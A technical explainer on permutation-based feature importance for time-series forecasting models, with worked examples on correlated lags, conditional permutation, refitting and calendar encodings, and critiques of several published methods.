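The method finds the important window by elimination. It searches for the longest stretch at the start of the run that it can swap with little damage, then does the same at the end, and keeps the steps in between. The damage from swapping each stretch must be less than $(1-\gamma)/2$ of the input's overall score, where the user chooses $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 5%. Each search starts with half the run, then extends the stretch if the damage is small and shortens it if the damage is large. A run of 48 steps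 has 1,176 possible contiguous windows, but this binary search finds each boundary in about six trials.

In the difference example, swapping everything except the last value raises the error by 2.0, ten times the score for the whole run, because the swap separates the two values that the forecaster subtracts. Sood and Craven expect such inflated scores, which cause the search to shrink the discarded stretch until it contains no important steps. Here the stretch would correctly end just before the last two values. TIME then reorders the values inside the window to test whether their order matters. This test would show that order matters for the difference forecaster but not for the one that averages.

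TIME tests each of these results for statistical significance. If $n$ of $K$ shuffles give an error no higher than the original data, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{n+1}{K+1}.$$

If all 50 shuffles make the forecasts worse, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. TIME tests the window only if the input as a whole passes, and the order only if the window passes. Because it runs many tests, it also adjusts the results to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, to 10%.

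Sood and Craven tried the method on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 instances and 10 inputs of 20 time steps. Only five of the inputs affected the outcome, which, according to an earlier version of the paper, depended on a maximum, a plain average or a weighted average over one window of each relevant input. They analysed models that approximated these known formulas, not trained networks. The table compares the method's classification results with those of SAGE, a method based on Shapley values from game theory.

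| Method | Relevant inputs found | False findings | Windows reported (true number 5) | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 93.0% | 3.7% | 4.9 | 371 s |
| Shuffling single positions | 83.6% | 16.4% | 9.3 | 1,478 s |
| Single positions, with significance tests | 32.6% | 2.4% | 2.7 | 1,478 s |
| SAGE | 80.6% | 19.4% | 11.1 | 15,384 s |

The comparison favors TIME because TIME always reports one window per input, and the artificial models had exactly that structure. It also favors the methods without significance tests, because Sood and Craven gave them the number of inputs to report. The version that tests single positions may have done poorly because it used too few shuffles. If it also used 50, no p-value could be below 1/51. With 200 positions to test, the adjustment for multiple tests would then find no position significant unless at least 40 reached that minimum.

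Sood and Craven also applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts from the first 48 hours in intensive care whether a patient will die in hospital. They found that 31 of the network's 76 inputs were important. The windows for these inputs were almost always near the end of the 48 hours, and for some inputs the order of the values mattered. As a check, they retrained the LSTM on only those inputs and windows. The retrained model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, was 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the original.

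This is weaker support than it looks, because retraining with 31 inputs and windows picked at random still gave 0.801 on average, so many of the inputs can replace one another. Retraining also measures which inputs contain useful information, not which ones the original network relied on. Shuffling single positions did just as well on this check, at 0.837, though its selection was scattered over 225 separate windows.

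TIME assumes that all runs have the same length and regular spacing, and that each input has a single important window. The last assumption fits intensive care better than electricity demand. If a forecaster used demand from one hour ago and 24 hours ago, TIME would return one window covering the whole day. Sood and Craven also acknowledge that swapping can create unrealistic combinations and inflate the scores of correlated inputs. The more recent *TempShap* (2026) scores individual past time steps.

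### Comparing two models of solar storms

Swapping runs also lets researchers compare very different models. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (Ali, Sadykov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a transformer and a random forest. Both models predict whether a dangerous burst of solar protons will begin within the next 15, 30 or 60 minutes. Electrons from the same eruption travel faster, so their arrival can serve as a warning. The inputs are ten channels of electron measurements and three flags that mark missing data, over the preceding 3, 6 or 12 hours. Some versions add two X-ray channels and a flag for them. The transformer processes the measurements directly, while the forest uses their means, standard deviations and slopes over parts of the window.

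Ali and colleagues tested nine configurations, combining three window lengths with three lead times. For each configuration, they divided the 1997–2020 record into seven overlapping chronological blocks, or folds. They trained on the earlier part of each fold and tested on the later part, leaving a gap so that no training window overlapped a test window. To shuffle a channel, they replaced its series in each test window with its complete series from another test window, and they repeated this five times per channel. They measured skill with the true skill statistic, which is the share of events caught minus the share of quiet windows wrongly flagged as events. A channel's score is the fraction of this skill lost in the swap, and they report the median over folds.

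Both models relied most on the channels with the lowest electron energies.

| Channel | Forest | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons, 0.045–0.062 MeV | 0.064 | 0.131 |
| Electrons, 0.062–0.103 MeV | 0.060 | 0.066 |
| Electrons, 0.103–0.175 MeV | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Electrons, 1.080 MeV | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Sum over all channels | 0.154 | 0.230 |

The X-ray channels that Ali and colleagues added had a median score of zero in both models. The slowest electrons in the data mattered most, even though faster ones arrive earlier. Ali and colleagues suggest that the low-energy channels have less noise, so the models can detect a rise sooner.

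The models' agreement on the leading channels is more convincing than the difference in the size of their scores. Ali and colleagues calculated the scores for only one training run per fold, and the transformer's skill varied much more between runs than the forest's. Three of the seven folds in each configuration had only two events in the test period, so one missed event could change the skill drastically. Shuffling the leading channel caused no measurable loss in 25% to 32% of folds, but a loss of at least 20% to 50% in the most affected quarter, depending on the version of the model.

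The models may still make substantial use of the electron data despite the small sums. Ali and colleagues attribute the small sums to redundancy, since the remaining channels can make up for the swapped one. Their formula also allows swapping a group of channels together, with all the replacement series taken from the same other window. Swapping groups would test this explanation, but they scored only single channels.

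Swapping whole series separates a channel from the other channels as well as from the target, although they write that it removes only the association with the target. Three of the channels are nested, so that electrons above 0.6 MeV include those above 2 MeV, which include those above 4 MeV. Swapping one of these alone can produce a window with more electrons above 2 MeV than above 0.6 MeV, which is physically impossible. Permuting all three together would avoid this.

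### AutoGluon's default

Software often sets the shuffling scheme by default. AutoGluon is an open-source library that trains and combines many forecasting models, usually for a collection of related series called items, such as the sales of different products. By default, its *TimeSeriesPredictor.feature_importance* method shuffles a feature's values across both items and time steps. This is column shuffling before windowing, except that it also mixes values between series. A television's price on one day can be assigned to a carton of milk on another. If each product's price hardly changes, the shuffled data contain jumps that no product ever had, and the score may be large for that reason alone.

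By default, the tool samples 50 items, repeats the shuffle five times and measures the error over the last forecast horizon of each series, which is the final 28 days for a 28-day horizon. If none of those days is a holiday, the score for a holiday indicator does not measure how much the indicator helps the model forecast real holidays. It mostly measures the error caused by false holidays, which the shuffle moves in from other dates. The user can supply other data, and the documentation recommends data held out from training. It also recommends increasing the number of items before the number of shuffles.

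The alternative "naive" setting replaces the whole feature with its median, or with its most common value if the feature is categorical. This creates no artificial jumps. In the difference example, it would give a score of 0.1, exactly the value of the lost information. But a constant can also be unrealistic if the feature normally varies a lot.

According to AutoGluon's documentation, a negative score means that the feature is probably harmful and that a model trained without it should do better. A slightly negative score can be due to chance, so the only way to tell whether leaving the feature out helps is to retrain the model without it and compare the results.

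Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, report as a preliminary finding that permutation importance gave unstable and inconsistent results when they applied it directly to an AutoGluon ensemble. They attribute this to known weaknesses of permutation methods, but the shuffling scheme and the short scoring period may also have contributed. They instead explained a simpler model trained to imitate the ensemble's forecasts, which adds the risk that this model reaches similar forecasts in a different way.

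### Forecasts that use their own predictions

A recursive forecaster feeds its own predictions back in as lags, so lag 1 is a prediction after the first step. The analyst also has to decide whether to shuffle these predictions.

One option is to swap only the observed history at the start of the forecast and let the forecaster run from there. The score then measures how much the whole forecast depends on the recent past, including errors that earlier predictions pass on to later ones. The program must use the swapped history at every step. The observation that is lag 1 at the first step becomes lag 2 at the second, so if the program swaps only the lag 1 column at the first step, the model receives the true value at the second.

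The other option is to shuffle lag 1 again at every step. In this case, the source of the replacements is important. Suppose a forecaster predicts 0.95 times the previous value of a series with mean 0 and variance 1, and its errors are unrelated to the starting value. After 24 steps, the forecast is $0.95^{24}$, or 0.29, times the starting value. Swapping only the starting values raises the squared error at that step by

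$$2 \times 0.29^2 \approx 0.17.$$

Swapping predictions between forecasts at the same step gives the same result. But if the program fills lag 1 with random observations at every step, the rise is

$$0.95^2 + 0.29^2 \approx 0.99.$$

By step 24, the forecaster's predictions have shrunk towards the mean, so observations vary much more than the inputs it would normally receive. The higher score is therefore mostly an artefact. Each prediction should be replaced with another prediction for the same step.

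Outside inputs, such as a weather forecast, raise a similar question. SAP's *Permutation Feature Importance for Time Series* describes a tool that shuffles only these inputs, called exogenous regressors. In a recursive forecaster, changing the weather at one step also changes the predictions that serve as lags later on. Suppose the forecast is half the previous value plus the weather input, which has variance 1 and is independent from one step to the next. Swapping the weather for the whole horizon raises the squared error at the second step by 2.5 if the altered predictions feed back, which measures the weather's total effect on the forecast. If the analyst keeps the lags at their original values, the increase is 2.0, which measures only the direct effect at that step.

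These choices don't arise for a network that outputs the whole horizon at once, since it never uses its own predictions as inputs. Either way, it is best to report a score for each step ahead. In the 0.95 example, the score for swapping the starting value falls from 1.81 at the first step to 0.17 at the 24th, and an average over the horizon would not show this decline.

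## Scoring past values that resemble one another

When a forecasting model takes several lags as separate inputs, it receives much of the same information more than once. In hourly demand data, for example, demand one hour ago is a good guide to demand two hours ago. If an analyst shuffles one lag, most of its information remains in the neighbouring lags. Shuffling also creates combinations of values that the real series never produces. The score of a single lag can therefore be far from the accuracy the model would lose without it, and the scores of several lags do not add up to the score of the group.

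### Three sets of scores for one forecaster

Suppose a series follows the autoregression

$$y_t = 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 0.3\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the noise has variance 1. The series then has a variance of 4.14, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.6/(1 − 0.3), or 0.857. A forecaster that knows the two coefficients has a mean squared error of 1. The table shows how much the error rises under three methods.

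| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Both lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 2.98 | 0.75 | 6.28 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.79 | 0.20 | 6.28 |
| Refit comparison | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.14 |

The ordinary scores follow from the linear-model formula, twice the squared coefficient times the variance. For lag 1 this is 2 × 0.36 × 4.14 = 2.98. Conditional permutation replaces only the part of lag 1 that lag 2 cannot predict, which has a variance of

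$$4.14 \times (1-0.857^2) = 1.10,$$

so the score falls to 2 × 0.36 × 1.10 = 0.79. When both lags are replaced there is no other input to condition on, and the two kinds of permutation coincide.

The ordinary score overstates how much a forecaster needs lag 1. Shuffling lag 1 raises the error from 1 to 3.98, almost as high as the 4.14 of a forecaster that always predicts the mean. But a forecaster trained without lag 1 would predict 0.81 times lag 2 and have an error of only 1.40. Together, the two lags reduce the error by 3.14 compared with always predicting the mean. The increases in error from removing each lag separately and retraining add up to only 0.50. The remaining 2.64 of the reduction comes from information that either lag can supply.

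The single ordinary scores add up to 3.73, well short of 6.28. When the analyst shuffles both lags with the same reordering, a row that receives a value of lag 1 that is too high usually receives a value of lag 2 that is too high as well. Because both coefficients are positive, the two mistakes push the forecast in the same direction. Squaring the combined mistake adds a term of

$$4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \times \text{Cov}(y_{t-1}, y_{t-2}) = 2.56,$$

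which accounts for the difference, apart from rounding. Shuffling the two lags with separate reorderings gives 5.01, so a program that draws a new order for each column does not compute the joint score.

Measuring a group's joint score requires shuffling its values together. Some analysts instead report the highest individual score in the group, which here would be 2.98, less than half the joint score. The highest individual score can also be too high. For the forecaster that predicts the difference between the last two values of an input, replacing either value alone raised the error by 2.0, while replacing the two as a pair raised it by only 0.2.

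The refit comparison gives exactly half the conditional score in every column. Retraining a forecaster without lag 1 removes the unpredictable part of lag 1, which raises its error by 0.36 × 1.10 = 0.40. Conditional permutation doubles that increase because the forecaster also uses a false replacement for that part. If the analyst draws $M$ replacements for each row and averages the forecasts before computing the error, the false parts partly cancel out and the factor of 2 becomes $1 + 1/M$. With ten replacements, lag 1 would score 0.44. Ordinary permutation gives either lag 7.5 times its refit score, because it also destroys what the other lag could have supplied.

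### Extrapolation

In the series above, neighbouring values differ by more than 5 in about four of every million pairs. After an ordinary shuffle of lag 1, the two lags differ by that much in 8% of rows. The linear forecaster can handle such rows because its formula is the same everywhere. A neural network's training data contains almost none of them, so its forecasts there depend on how it happens to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch consider this extrapolation the main reason permutation scores mislead. In their example, a model's inputs include both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

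Permutation can give a recurrent forecaster contradictory inputs. In Petneházi's windows, the same count appears in the lag 1, lag 2 and lag 3 columns, so shuffling only the lag 1 column gives the network two different values for the same hour.

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation with known coefficients. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Inputs 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, input 6 had 0, and inputs 7 to 10 had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Hooker and Mentch fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units to 2,000 rows, scored each input by permutation on the same rows, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

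With independent inputs, all three models ranked the inputs by their coefficients. Hooker and Mentch then gave inputs 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9. The linear regression kept the same ranking, but the forest and the neural network placed inputs 1 and 2 above inputs 3, 4 and 5, which have the same coefficient, and often above input 9, which has a larger one. The ranks were distorted only when the inputs were correlated and the model was flexible. In a further test, more data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but strongly correlated inputs still ranked too high with 5,000 rows.

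To find out why, they trained models on 200 rows in which the outcome depended only on input 1, and input 2 was correlated with input 1. Among the real rows, the random forest's predictions changed with input 1 and hardly at all with input 2. Away from the real rows, where most of the shuffled rows lie, the predictions changed with both inputs, so shuffling input 2 raised the error. A hundred neural networks trained in the same way disagreed more with one another the farther the inputs were from the data, and these erratic predictions also inflate the error after a shuffle.

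Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-input test and confirmed only part of this. When they computed scores on new data, the forest again inflated the scores of inputs 1 and 2, but the neural network's and linear model's scores stayed close to those for independent inputs. The network's mean squared error was about 0.01, equal to the noise variance, so it had practically learned the linear formula and could extrapolate it correctly beyond the data. The forest's error was 0.12. Neural networks therefore do not always inflate the scores of correlated inputs. But a demand series has no such simple formula for an LSTM to learn, and a low error on the test period is no evidence that the network gives sensible forecasts for shuffled windows.

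### When ordinary shuffling is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue instead for drawing replacement values without regard to the other inputs. They were writing about SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a single prediction among the inputs, and were not replying to Hooker and Mentch, but their argument also applies to permutation importance. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, so the way to learn what one input does is to change it and hold the others fixed, as in an experiment. On this view, how the inputs are related in the outside world doesn't affect what the model does with them.

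Their example is a function of two inputs that returns the first, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. With replacements that keep the inputs equal, the Shapley value of the second input is 0.25 or −0.25, although the function ignores that input. With unconditional replacements, its Shapley value is 0.

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, conditional permutation leaves their values unchanged, so both inputs score 0 and the function appears to use neither. Refitting also gives 0 for both, since each input can replace the other. If a forecaster predicts perfectly with this function, ordinary permutation gives 0.5 for the first input and 0 for the second, which correctly describes the function.

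Adding an input that has no effect on the forecasts can still change the conditional scores of the other inputs. Suppose we add lag 3 to the two-lag example with a coefficient of 0. The forecasts and the ordinary scores stay the same. But lag 3 helps to predict the other two lags, so the conditional score of lag 1 falls from 0.79 to 0.72 and that of lag 2 from 0.20 to 0.14.

Janzing and colleagues supported their argument with experiments that used only linear functions, because the correct attribution is known for these. Unconditional replacement came closer to that attribution than conditional replacement did. However, extrapolation does no harm with linear functions, so the experiments do not test Hooker and Mentch's objection.

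Ordinary shuffling is right if an analyst wants to know which inputs a network's function responds to, or what would happen if a temperature sensor sent unrelated readings, because the response to unrealistic combinations is then part of what the analyst wants to measure. If the analyst wants to know how much an input adds to accuracy on real data beyond what the other inputs supply, a score that comes mostly from impossible windows is misleading, and conditional permutation or refitting is better. The case for ordinary shuffling is weaker for neighbouring lags than for separate sensors. A false reading at lag 1 moves to lag 2 an hour later, so even a broken meter does not corrupt lag 1 for long without also corrupting lag 2.

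### Shuffling lags together

Joint permutation is the simplest remedy because it needs no additional model. Before computing any scores, the analyst groups inputs that carry much of the same information. The analyst then swaps whole runs between windows, as for a single input, but uses the same reordering for every input in the group.

In Petneházi's networks, lags 1, 2 and 3 belong in one group because their columns contain copies of the same measurements. Over a 16-hour window, they cover the 18 hours before the forecast, whereas lag 24 covers hours 24 to 39 before it. Shuffling the three lags together keeps the copies of each hour's measurement equal.

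The joint score measures how much the forecaster relies on the recent past as a whole, which is often what the analyst wanted to know. It does not rank the values within the group. The forecaster still has to extrapolate somewhat, because the shuffled group no longer fits the inputs outside it. For example, a mild night's demand may follow a cold evening's peak. A larger group reduces this problem but makes the score less specific.

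*Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags* (2026) uses blocks of this kind to study day-ahead electricity prices in Texas. It compares models with and without past prices, and measures how much each input's share of the total permutation score falls when the model includes price lags. A "suppression ratio" near 1 means that the lags have absorbed almost all of an input's importance, and a ratio near 0 means that the input has kept it. The ratio for a whole block shows whether the block has lost importance as a whole or its members have only lost it to one another.

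However, shares can also fall without any absorption. Suppose two inputs have raw scores of 6 and 4, and a newly added price lag scores 90. Even if the first two raw scores stay the same, their shares drop from 60% and 40% to 6% and 4%. The ratio would wrongly suggest almost complete absorption. Comparing the raw scores from both models would distinguish the two cases.

### Conditional permutation by residuals

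The analyst can score one lag separately, without creating impossible values, by shuffling only the part of that lag that the other inputs do not predict. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) analyse this approach in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*.

1. Fit a model that predicts the chosen input from all the others. A linear regression or a small forest is often enough.
2. Subtract its predictions from the real values to get the residuals.
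3. Shuffle the residuals across the rows of the test period.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new row.
5. Run the forecaster with these values and record the rise in error.

In the two-lag series, the predicted value of lag 1 is 0.857 times lag 2. If lag 2 is 3 and lag 1 is 4, the prediction is 2.57 and the residual is 1.43. Replacing that residual with −0.80 from another row would change lag 1 to 1.77, which is a typical value when lag 2 is 3. An ordinary shuffle could have changed lag 1 to −4, which would be unusual for that row.

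The new values follow the right distribution only if the residual is independent of the other inputs, an assumption that Reyero Lobo and colleagues call additive innovation. Normally distributed data satisfy this assumption, but many energy series do not. For example, solar output is hard to predict at noon and always zero at midnight, so adding a noon residual to a midnight prediction can produce positive or negative output. Shuffling residuals only among rows with the same hour reduces this problem.

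The method has an advantage in detecting inputs that add nothing, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues call double robustness. If an input carries no information beyond the others, its score tends to zero as the data grow, provided that either the forecaster or the model of the inputs is accurate. A forecaster that does not use the input gives the same forecast whatever value replaces it. If the forecaster wrongly uses the input, replacements from an accurate model of the inputs still leave the average error unchanged, because they are as informative as the real values. The refit comparison lacks this protection because it subtracts the error of one model from that of another, and both models have to be accurate. The proofs assume independent rows, so they apply only loosely to overlapping windows.

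The analysis also assumes that no input is an exact function of the others, which is false for recurrent networks whose input windows contain copies of the same measurement. In Petneházi's windows, every value in the lag 2 column also appears in the lag 1 or lag 3 column. The other columns therefore predict lag 2 perfectly, leaving residuals of zero, and its conditional score is zero however heavily the network uses it. In the lag 1 column, only the most recent value has no copy elsewhere in the window, so the conditional score of lag 1 measures that one value. One should either remove the duplicates before scoring or score individual hourly measurements, replacing all copies of each at once.

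*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects that conditional permutation can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated inputs, and that it estimates the same quantity as dropping an input and refitting. If importance means how much the forecaster relies on an input, the two-lag table supports this objection, since lag 1 has twice the coefficient of lag 2 but scores only 0.79 out of a joint 6.28. Where it means unique information, a low score is correct. The objection that conditional permutation may still extrapolate is harder to answer. Some versions group rows into bins by similar values of the other inputs and shuffle only within each bin. With many inputs, few rows are similar, so the bins have to be wide, and shuffling again creates unrealistic combinations of values.

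### Shuffling residuals on a normal scale

Shuffling residuals can still produce values outside an input's possible range. For example, if an input must lie between 0 and 1, adding a residual of 0.2 to a prediction of 0.95 gives 1.15. To avoid this, Borgonovo and colleagues first rank each input's values and replace every value with the point of the standard normal distribution at the same rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the value at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. They then predict the chosen input from the others on this scale, shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions. Finally, they convert each result into the original value at the corresponding rank, so an extreme result becomes the highest or lowest value in the data.

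The altered data provably have the same joint distribution as the original data if the inputs follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal once each has been transformed to a normal distribution. Series that move together in calm periods but not in crises do not fit this description. Repeated values, such as the zeros in solar output at night, are also a practical difficulty because they have no natural order.

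In the ten-input test, the correct ordinary score of inputs 1 and 2 is 0.167. With a correlation of 0.9, the correct conditional score is only 0.033. The new method's scores were close to 0.033 with the linear model and the neural network, and varied more with the forest.

A second test used the Boston housing data, which has 13 inputs, 506 rows and house values with a variance of about 84. For a linear regression with products of pairs of inputs, ordinary shuffling of a land-zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, or 2.6 times the variance of the house values. With the new method, the error rose by 0.72. The score for the crime rate fell from 95 to 0.65. The regression had an R-squared of 0.92 on test data, so the problem could not be detected from its accuracy. A product of two inputs becomes very large when a shuffle pairs values that never occur together, so a linear model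 is no longer immune once it includes products. For the neural network, the ordinary score of the highway-access variable was about 300% higher than the new one. The forest, which had the inflated scores in the ten-input test, was much less affected. It is therefore hard to tell from the type of model alone how badly extrapolation distorts its scores.

The scores of 220 and 0.72 differ for two reasons, because the new score eliminates most of the extrapolation and also stops counting information that the zoning variable shares with other inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues separate these effects by plotting the predictions. After the ordinary shuffle, the predictions had a long tail of values that disappeared under the restricted shuffle. The same plot is easy to make for an LSTM, where forecasts of negative demand after a shuffle would be plain evidence of extrapolation.

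### A test for unreliable scores

Conditional methods need an extra model for every input, so it would help to know when ordinary scores are good enough. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a test for random forests. Each tree sorts rows into final groups, called leaves, and predicts for a new row from the training rows in its leaf. If a shuffled row is unlike the training rows in its leaf, the tree is extrapolating.

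The test works in four steps.

1. Add an artificial input of random numbers, independent of everything else, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one real input and measure the average distance from each row to the training rows in its leaves.
3. Do the same after shuffling the artificial input, which provides a baseline for the distance to expect without extrapolation.
4. Randomly exchange the two distances within each row many times, and count how often the average difference is more extreme than the real one. This share is the p-value.

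In a simulation with eight inputs, two of them correlated, box plots showed the middle half of the test's p-values for the correlated inputs between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent inputs had medians well above 0.5. The test also detected two inputs generated as the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which depend completely on each other but have zero correlation. Calendar inputs in time series are often encoded this way, and a correlation table would miss their dependence. In another simulation with six correlated inputs and two independent ones, ordinary permutation ranked the independent inputs last among the real inputs, while conditional permutation ranked them first.

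Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the correct one, so part of the gap they call inflation comes from information the past values share rather than from extrapolation. A low p-value is evidence that shuffled rows lie far from the training data, but it does not establish that the forest predicts badly there.

The test cannot be applied directly to an LSTM because an LSTM has no leaves. An analyst could instead measure the distance from each shuffled window to the nearest training windows, with an artificial input as the baseline, but this would describe the data and ignore how the network groups them. The number of inputs is a more serious limit. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of correlated inputs rose as the number of inputs grew from 10 to 250, until the test no longer detected them. With many inputs, all distances become similar. One of Petneházi's windows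 contains 368 numbers, so it would need summarising first.

### Refitting

A refit comparison avoids extrapolation because every model makes predictions only on real data. To score a group of lags, the analyst removes the whole group before retraining. The analyst can also shuffle the input in the training data and then retrain. Hooker and Mentch used this version on hourly bicycle rentals because it keeps the number of inputs the same. With a random forest and 14 inputs, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation but quite low after retraining. Someone choosing inputs by the ordinary score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year was more useful to a retrained model.

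Retraining a neural network without an input takes considerable computation and gives noisy results. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that two separately trained models have different errors for reasons unrelated to the missing input, and that these differences do not cancel out. In the two-lag example, removing lag 2 raises the error by 0.10. If the error of a trained network typically varies by 0.10 from one training run to the next, a single refit could easily show a lower error without lag 2. Training ten networks without each of Petneházi's 23 inputs in turn, plus ten with all the inputs, would take 240 training runs.

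Refitting the network without an input produces a different model, so it is useful for deciding whether to keep collecting that input. Permutation is better suited to questions about a network already in use.

In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) explain that a standard t-test is invalid for checking whether a conditional or refit score differs from zero, because the error differences it relies on lose their variance when the input is irrelevant. Their alternative creates two artificial versions of the input. The first adds a shuffled residual to a prediction of the input from the other inputs. The second is made the same way, except that the prediction also uses the outcome. If the input carries no unique information, the outcome does not help to predict it, so the forecaster's errors on the two versions should be similar. A paired test compares these errors. The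 method works with any trained model and needs no separate test data, but it also assumes independent observations.

### Replacing a lag by its prediction

In *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026) replace each lag in turn with a prediction of its value, instead of shuffling it, and measure how much the squared error rises. These increases form the autorelevance function, which they plot against the lag like an autocorrelation. They get the prediction from a linear regression on the other lags or, in the version they prefer, use the forecaster's own one-step forecast for that date.

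In the two-lag series, the regression replaces lag 1 with 0.857 times lag 2. The forecast becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.857\,y_{t-2} + 0.3\,y_{t-2} = 0.81\,y_{t-2},$$

which is the same forecast that a model retrained without lag 1 would make. The scores are therefore 0.40 and 0.10, the same as in the refit comparison, without any retraining of the forecaster. With one-step forecasts as replacements they are 0.36 and 0.09, because values from before lag 2 also help to fill the gap.

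This equality fails for a nonlinear forecaster. Suppose a network predicts the square of a normally distributed input that has variance 1 and is independent of the other inputs. Replacing the input with its best prediction, 0, makes the forecast 0 and raises the error by 3. A network retrained without the input would forecast the average square, 1, and its error would rise by only 2. The replaced history is also smoother than a real one, which could affect the forecasts of a network that responds to volatility.

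Cardenas and colleagues also define a partial autorelevance function, which uses Shapley values to average a lag's contribution over all combinations of the other lags being present or replaced. The name is somewhat confusing because the plain autorelevance function is the one that keeps the other lags fixed, as a partial autocorrelation does.

The first experiment used 1,000 simulated values of an autoregression with coefficients 0.4, 0 and −0.5 on lags 1, 2 and 3, with the last 20% kept for testing. With a fitted linear model, lags 1 and 3 scored clearly above zero and lag 2 scored close to zero. With a two-layer LSTM that took nine lags as inputs, lags 1 and 3 also scored well above the rest. The LSTM's test error was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the linear model.

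The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The autocorrelations at lags 1, 2 and 3 are 0.42, −0.04 and −0.52, so lag 2 looks unimportant even in a plain autocorrelation plot. Ordinary permutation would also give lag 2 a score of zero in a correctly fitted linear model. A series in which lag 2 has a coefficient of zero but a high autocorrelation would have been a better test of the method's main advantage.

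The second simulation added past noise terms to the same autoregression. The LSTM again relied most on lags 1 and 3, and the linear model also gave lag 2 a small score. That score is probably correct, because when the process is written using only past values, lag 2 has a coefficient of about 0.28, compared with 0.60 for lag 1 and −0.70 for lag 3.

The third series was nonlinear and seasonal. Each value depended on lags 1, 12 and 13 through a curve that flattens out at high and low values, and on the product of lags 1 and 12. The weights depended on the sign of lag 12. For example, when lag 12 was positive, the weight of lag 1 was 0.3 instead of 0.9. A convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters along the whole input window, was given 48 lags. Lags 1, 12 and 13 received the highest scores, but this is not evidence about LSTMs. The network's error was 0.479, slightly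 higher than the 0.470 of a linear seasonal model, so it had gained nothing from the nonlinearity.

The real data were monthly airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960, from which Cardenas and colleagues removed the trend and the yearly pattern. The linear seasonal model relied on lags 1, 12 and 13, as expected. A convolutional network relied on the same lags and on lag 9. The true lags are unknown, so lag 9 could be a weak real effect or a chance pattern that the network learned from 144 observations. Cardenas and colleagues write that the network forecast this series less well than the linear model, but they list a lower error for the network (0.51) than for the linear model (0.57).

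They warn that their preferred version depends on a good forecaster. The forecaster supplies the replacement values as well as the forecasts, so a poor one adds noise to the inputs on which it is judged. The regression version avoids this problem but did less well in the nonlinear and more complex cases. Comparing the two versions is a useful check, because a lag that scores high only when the network supplies the replacements may do so because the network forecasts that lag badly.

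## Scoring seasonal, calendar and trend inputs

Calendar inputs, like lags, often contain overlapping information. A model of hourly demand often receives the time of day in several forms, and yesterday's demand at the same hour also contains the daily pattern. Unlike most inputs, calendar inputs are functions of the date, so many combinations of their values are impossible rather than just rare.

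### How season enters a model

The simplest calendar input is a number, such as 0 to 23 for the hour. This puts 11 p.m. and midnight at opposite ends of the scale, although they are only an hour apart. One-hot encoding instead uses one indicator per period, so the hour becomes 24 columns, with a 1 in the column for the current hour and 0 in the rest. A model can then learn a separate level for every hour, but the encoding puts 8 a.m. no closer to 9 a.m. than to 8 p.m.

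A sine and cosine pair places the hours on a circle, like a clock face with 24 hours:

$$s_h = \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi h}{24}\right), \qquad c_h = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi h}{24}\right).$$

When the time of day is encoded as a sine and a cosine, midnight is the point (0, 1), 6 a.m. is (1, 0), noon is (0, −1) and 6 p.m. is (−1, 0). A model needs both columns because 1 a.m. and 11 a.m. have the same sine. *From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a pretrained model that treats each time step as a row of a table. Given only the sine of a base cycle, the model could not reproduce waves at any even multiple of the base frequency, but it could when given the cosine as well. Analysts usually add one pair per cycle. For example, the forecaster in *Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks* (2025) has six columns, a pair each for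 the day, the week and the year.

A flag is an input that is 1 when a condition holds, such as a public holiday or working hours, and 0 otherwise. A seasonal lag is the value one full cycle earlier, such as lag 24 or lag 168 in hourly data. It reflects the seasonal pattern at its recent size and anything unusual about that earlier day.

The choice of encoding can greatly affect accuracy. scikit-learn's *Time-related feature engineering* compares several encodings on two years of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., the same data Petneházi used. With a linear regression, the mean absolute error was 14.2% of peak demand when the hour, weekday and month were plain numbers, 12.5% with sine and cosine pairs, and 9.9% with indicators. One pair can only represent a single smooth rise and fall per day, but rentals on working days peak in the morning and evening. Boosted decision trees reached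 4.4% with plain numbers. A low permutation score for the hour may therefore mean only that the model cannot use the encoding well.

### Shuffling the hour as a single input

If an analyst shuffles only the sine column, a midnight row can receive the sine of 6 a.m. Its point becomes (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and matches no hour. When all hours are equally common, about 85% of rows leave the circle. The other 15% either keep their hour or move to its mirror image, for example from 3 a.m. to 9 p.m. The forecaster's error on the shuffled data therefore depends mostly on how it extrapolates.

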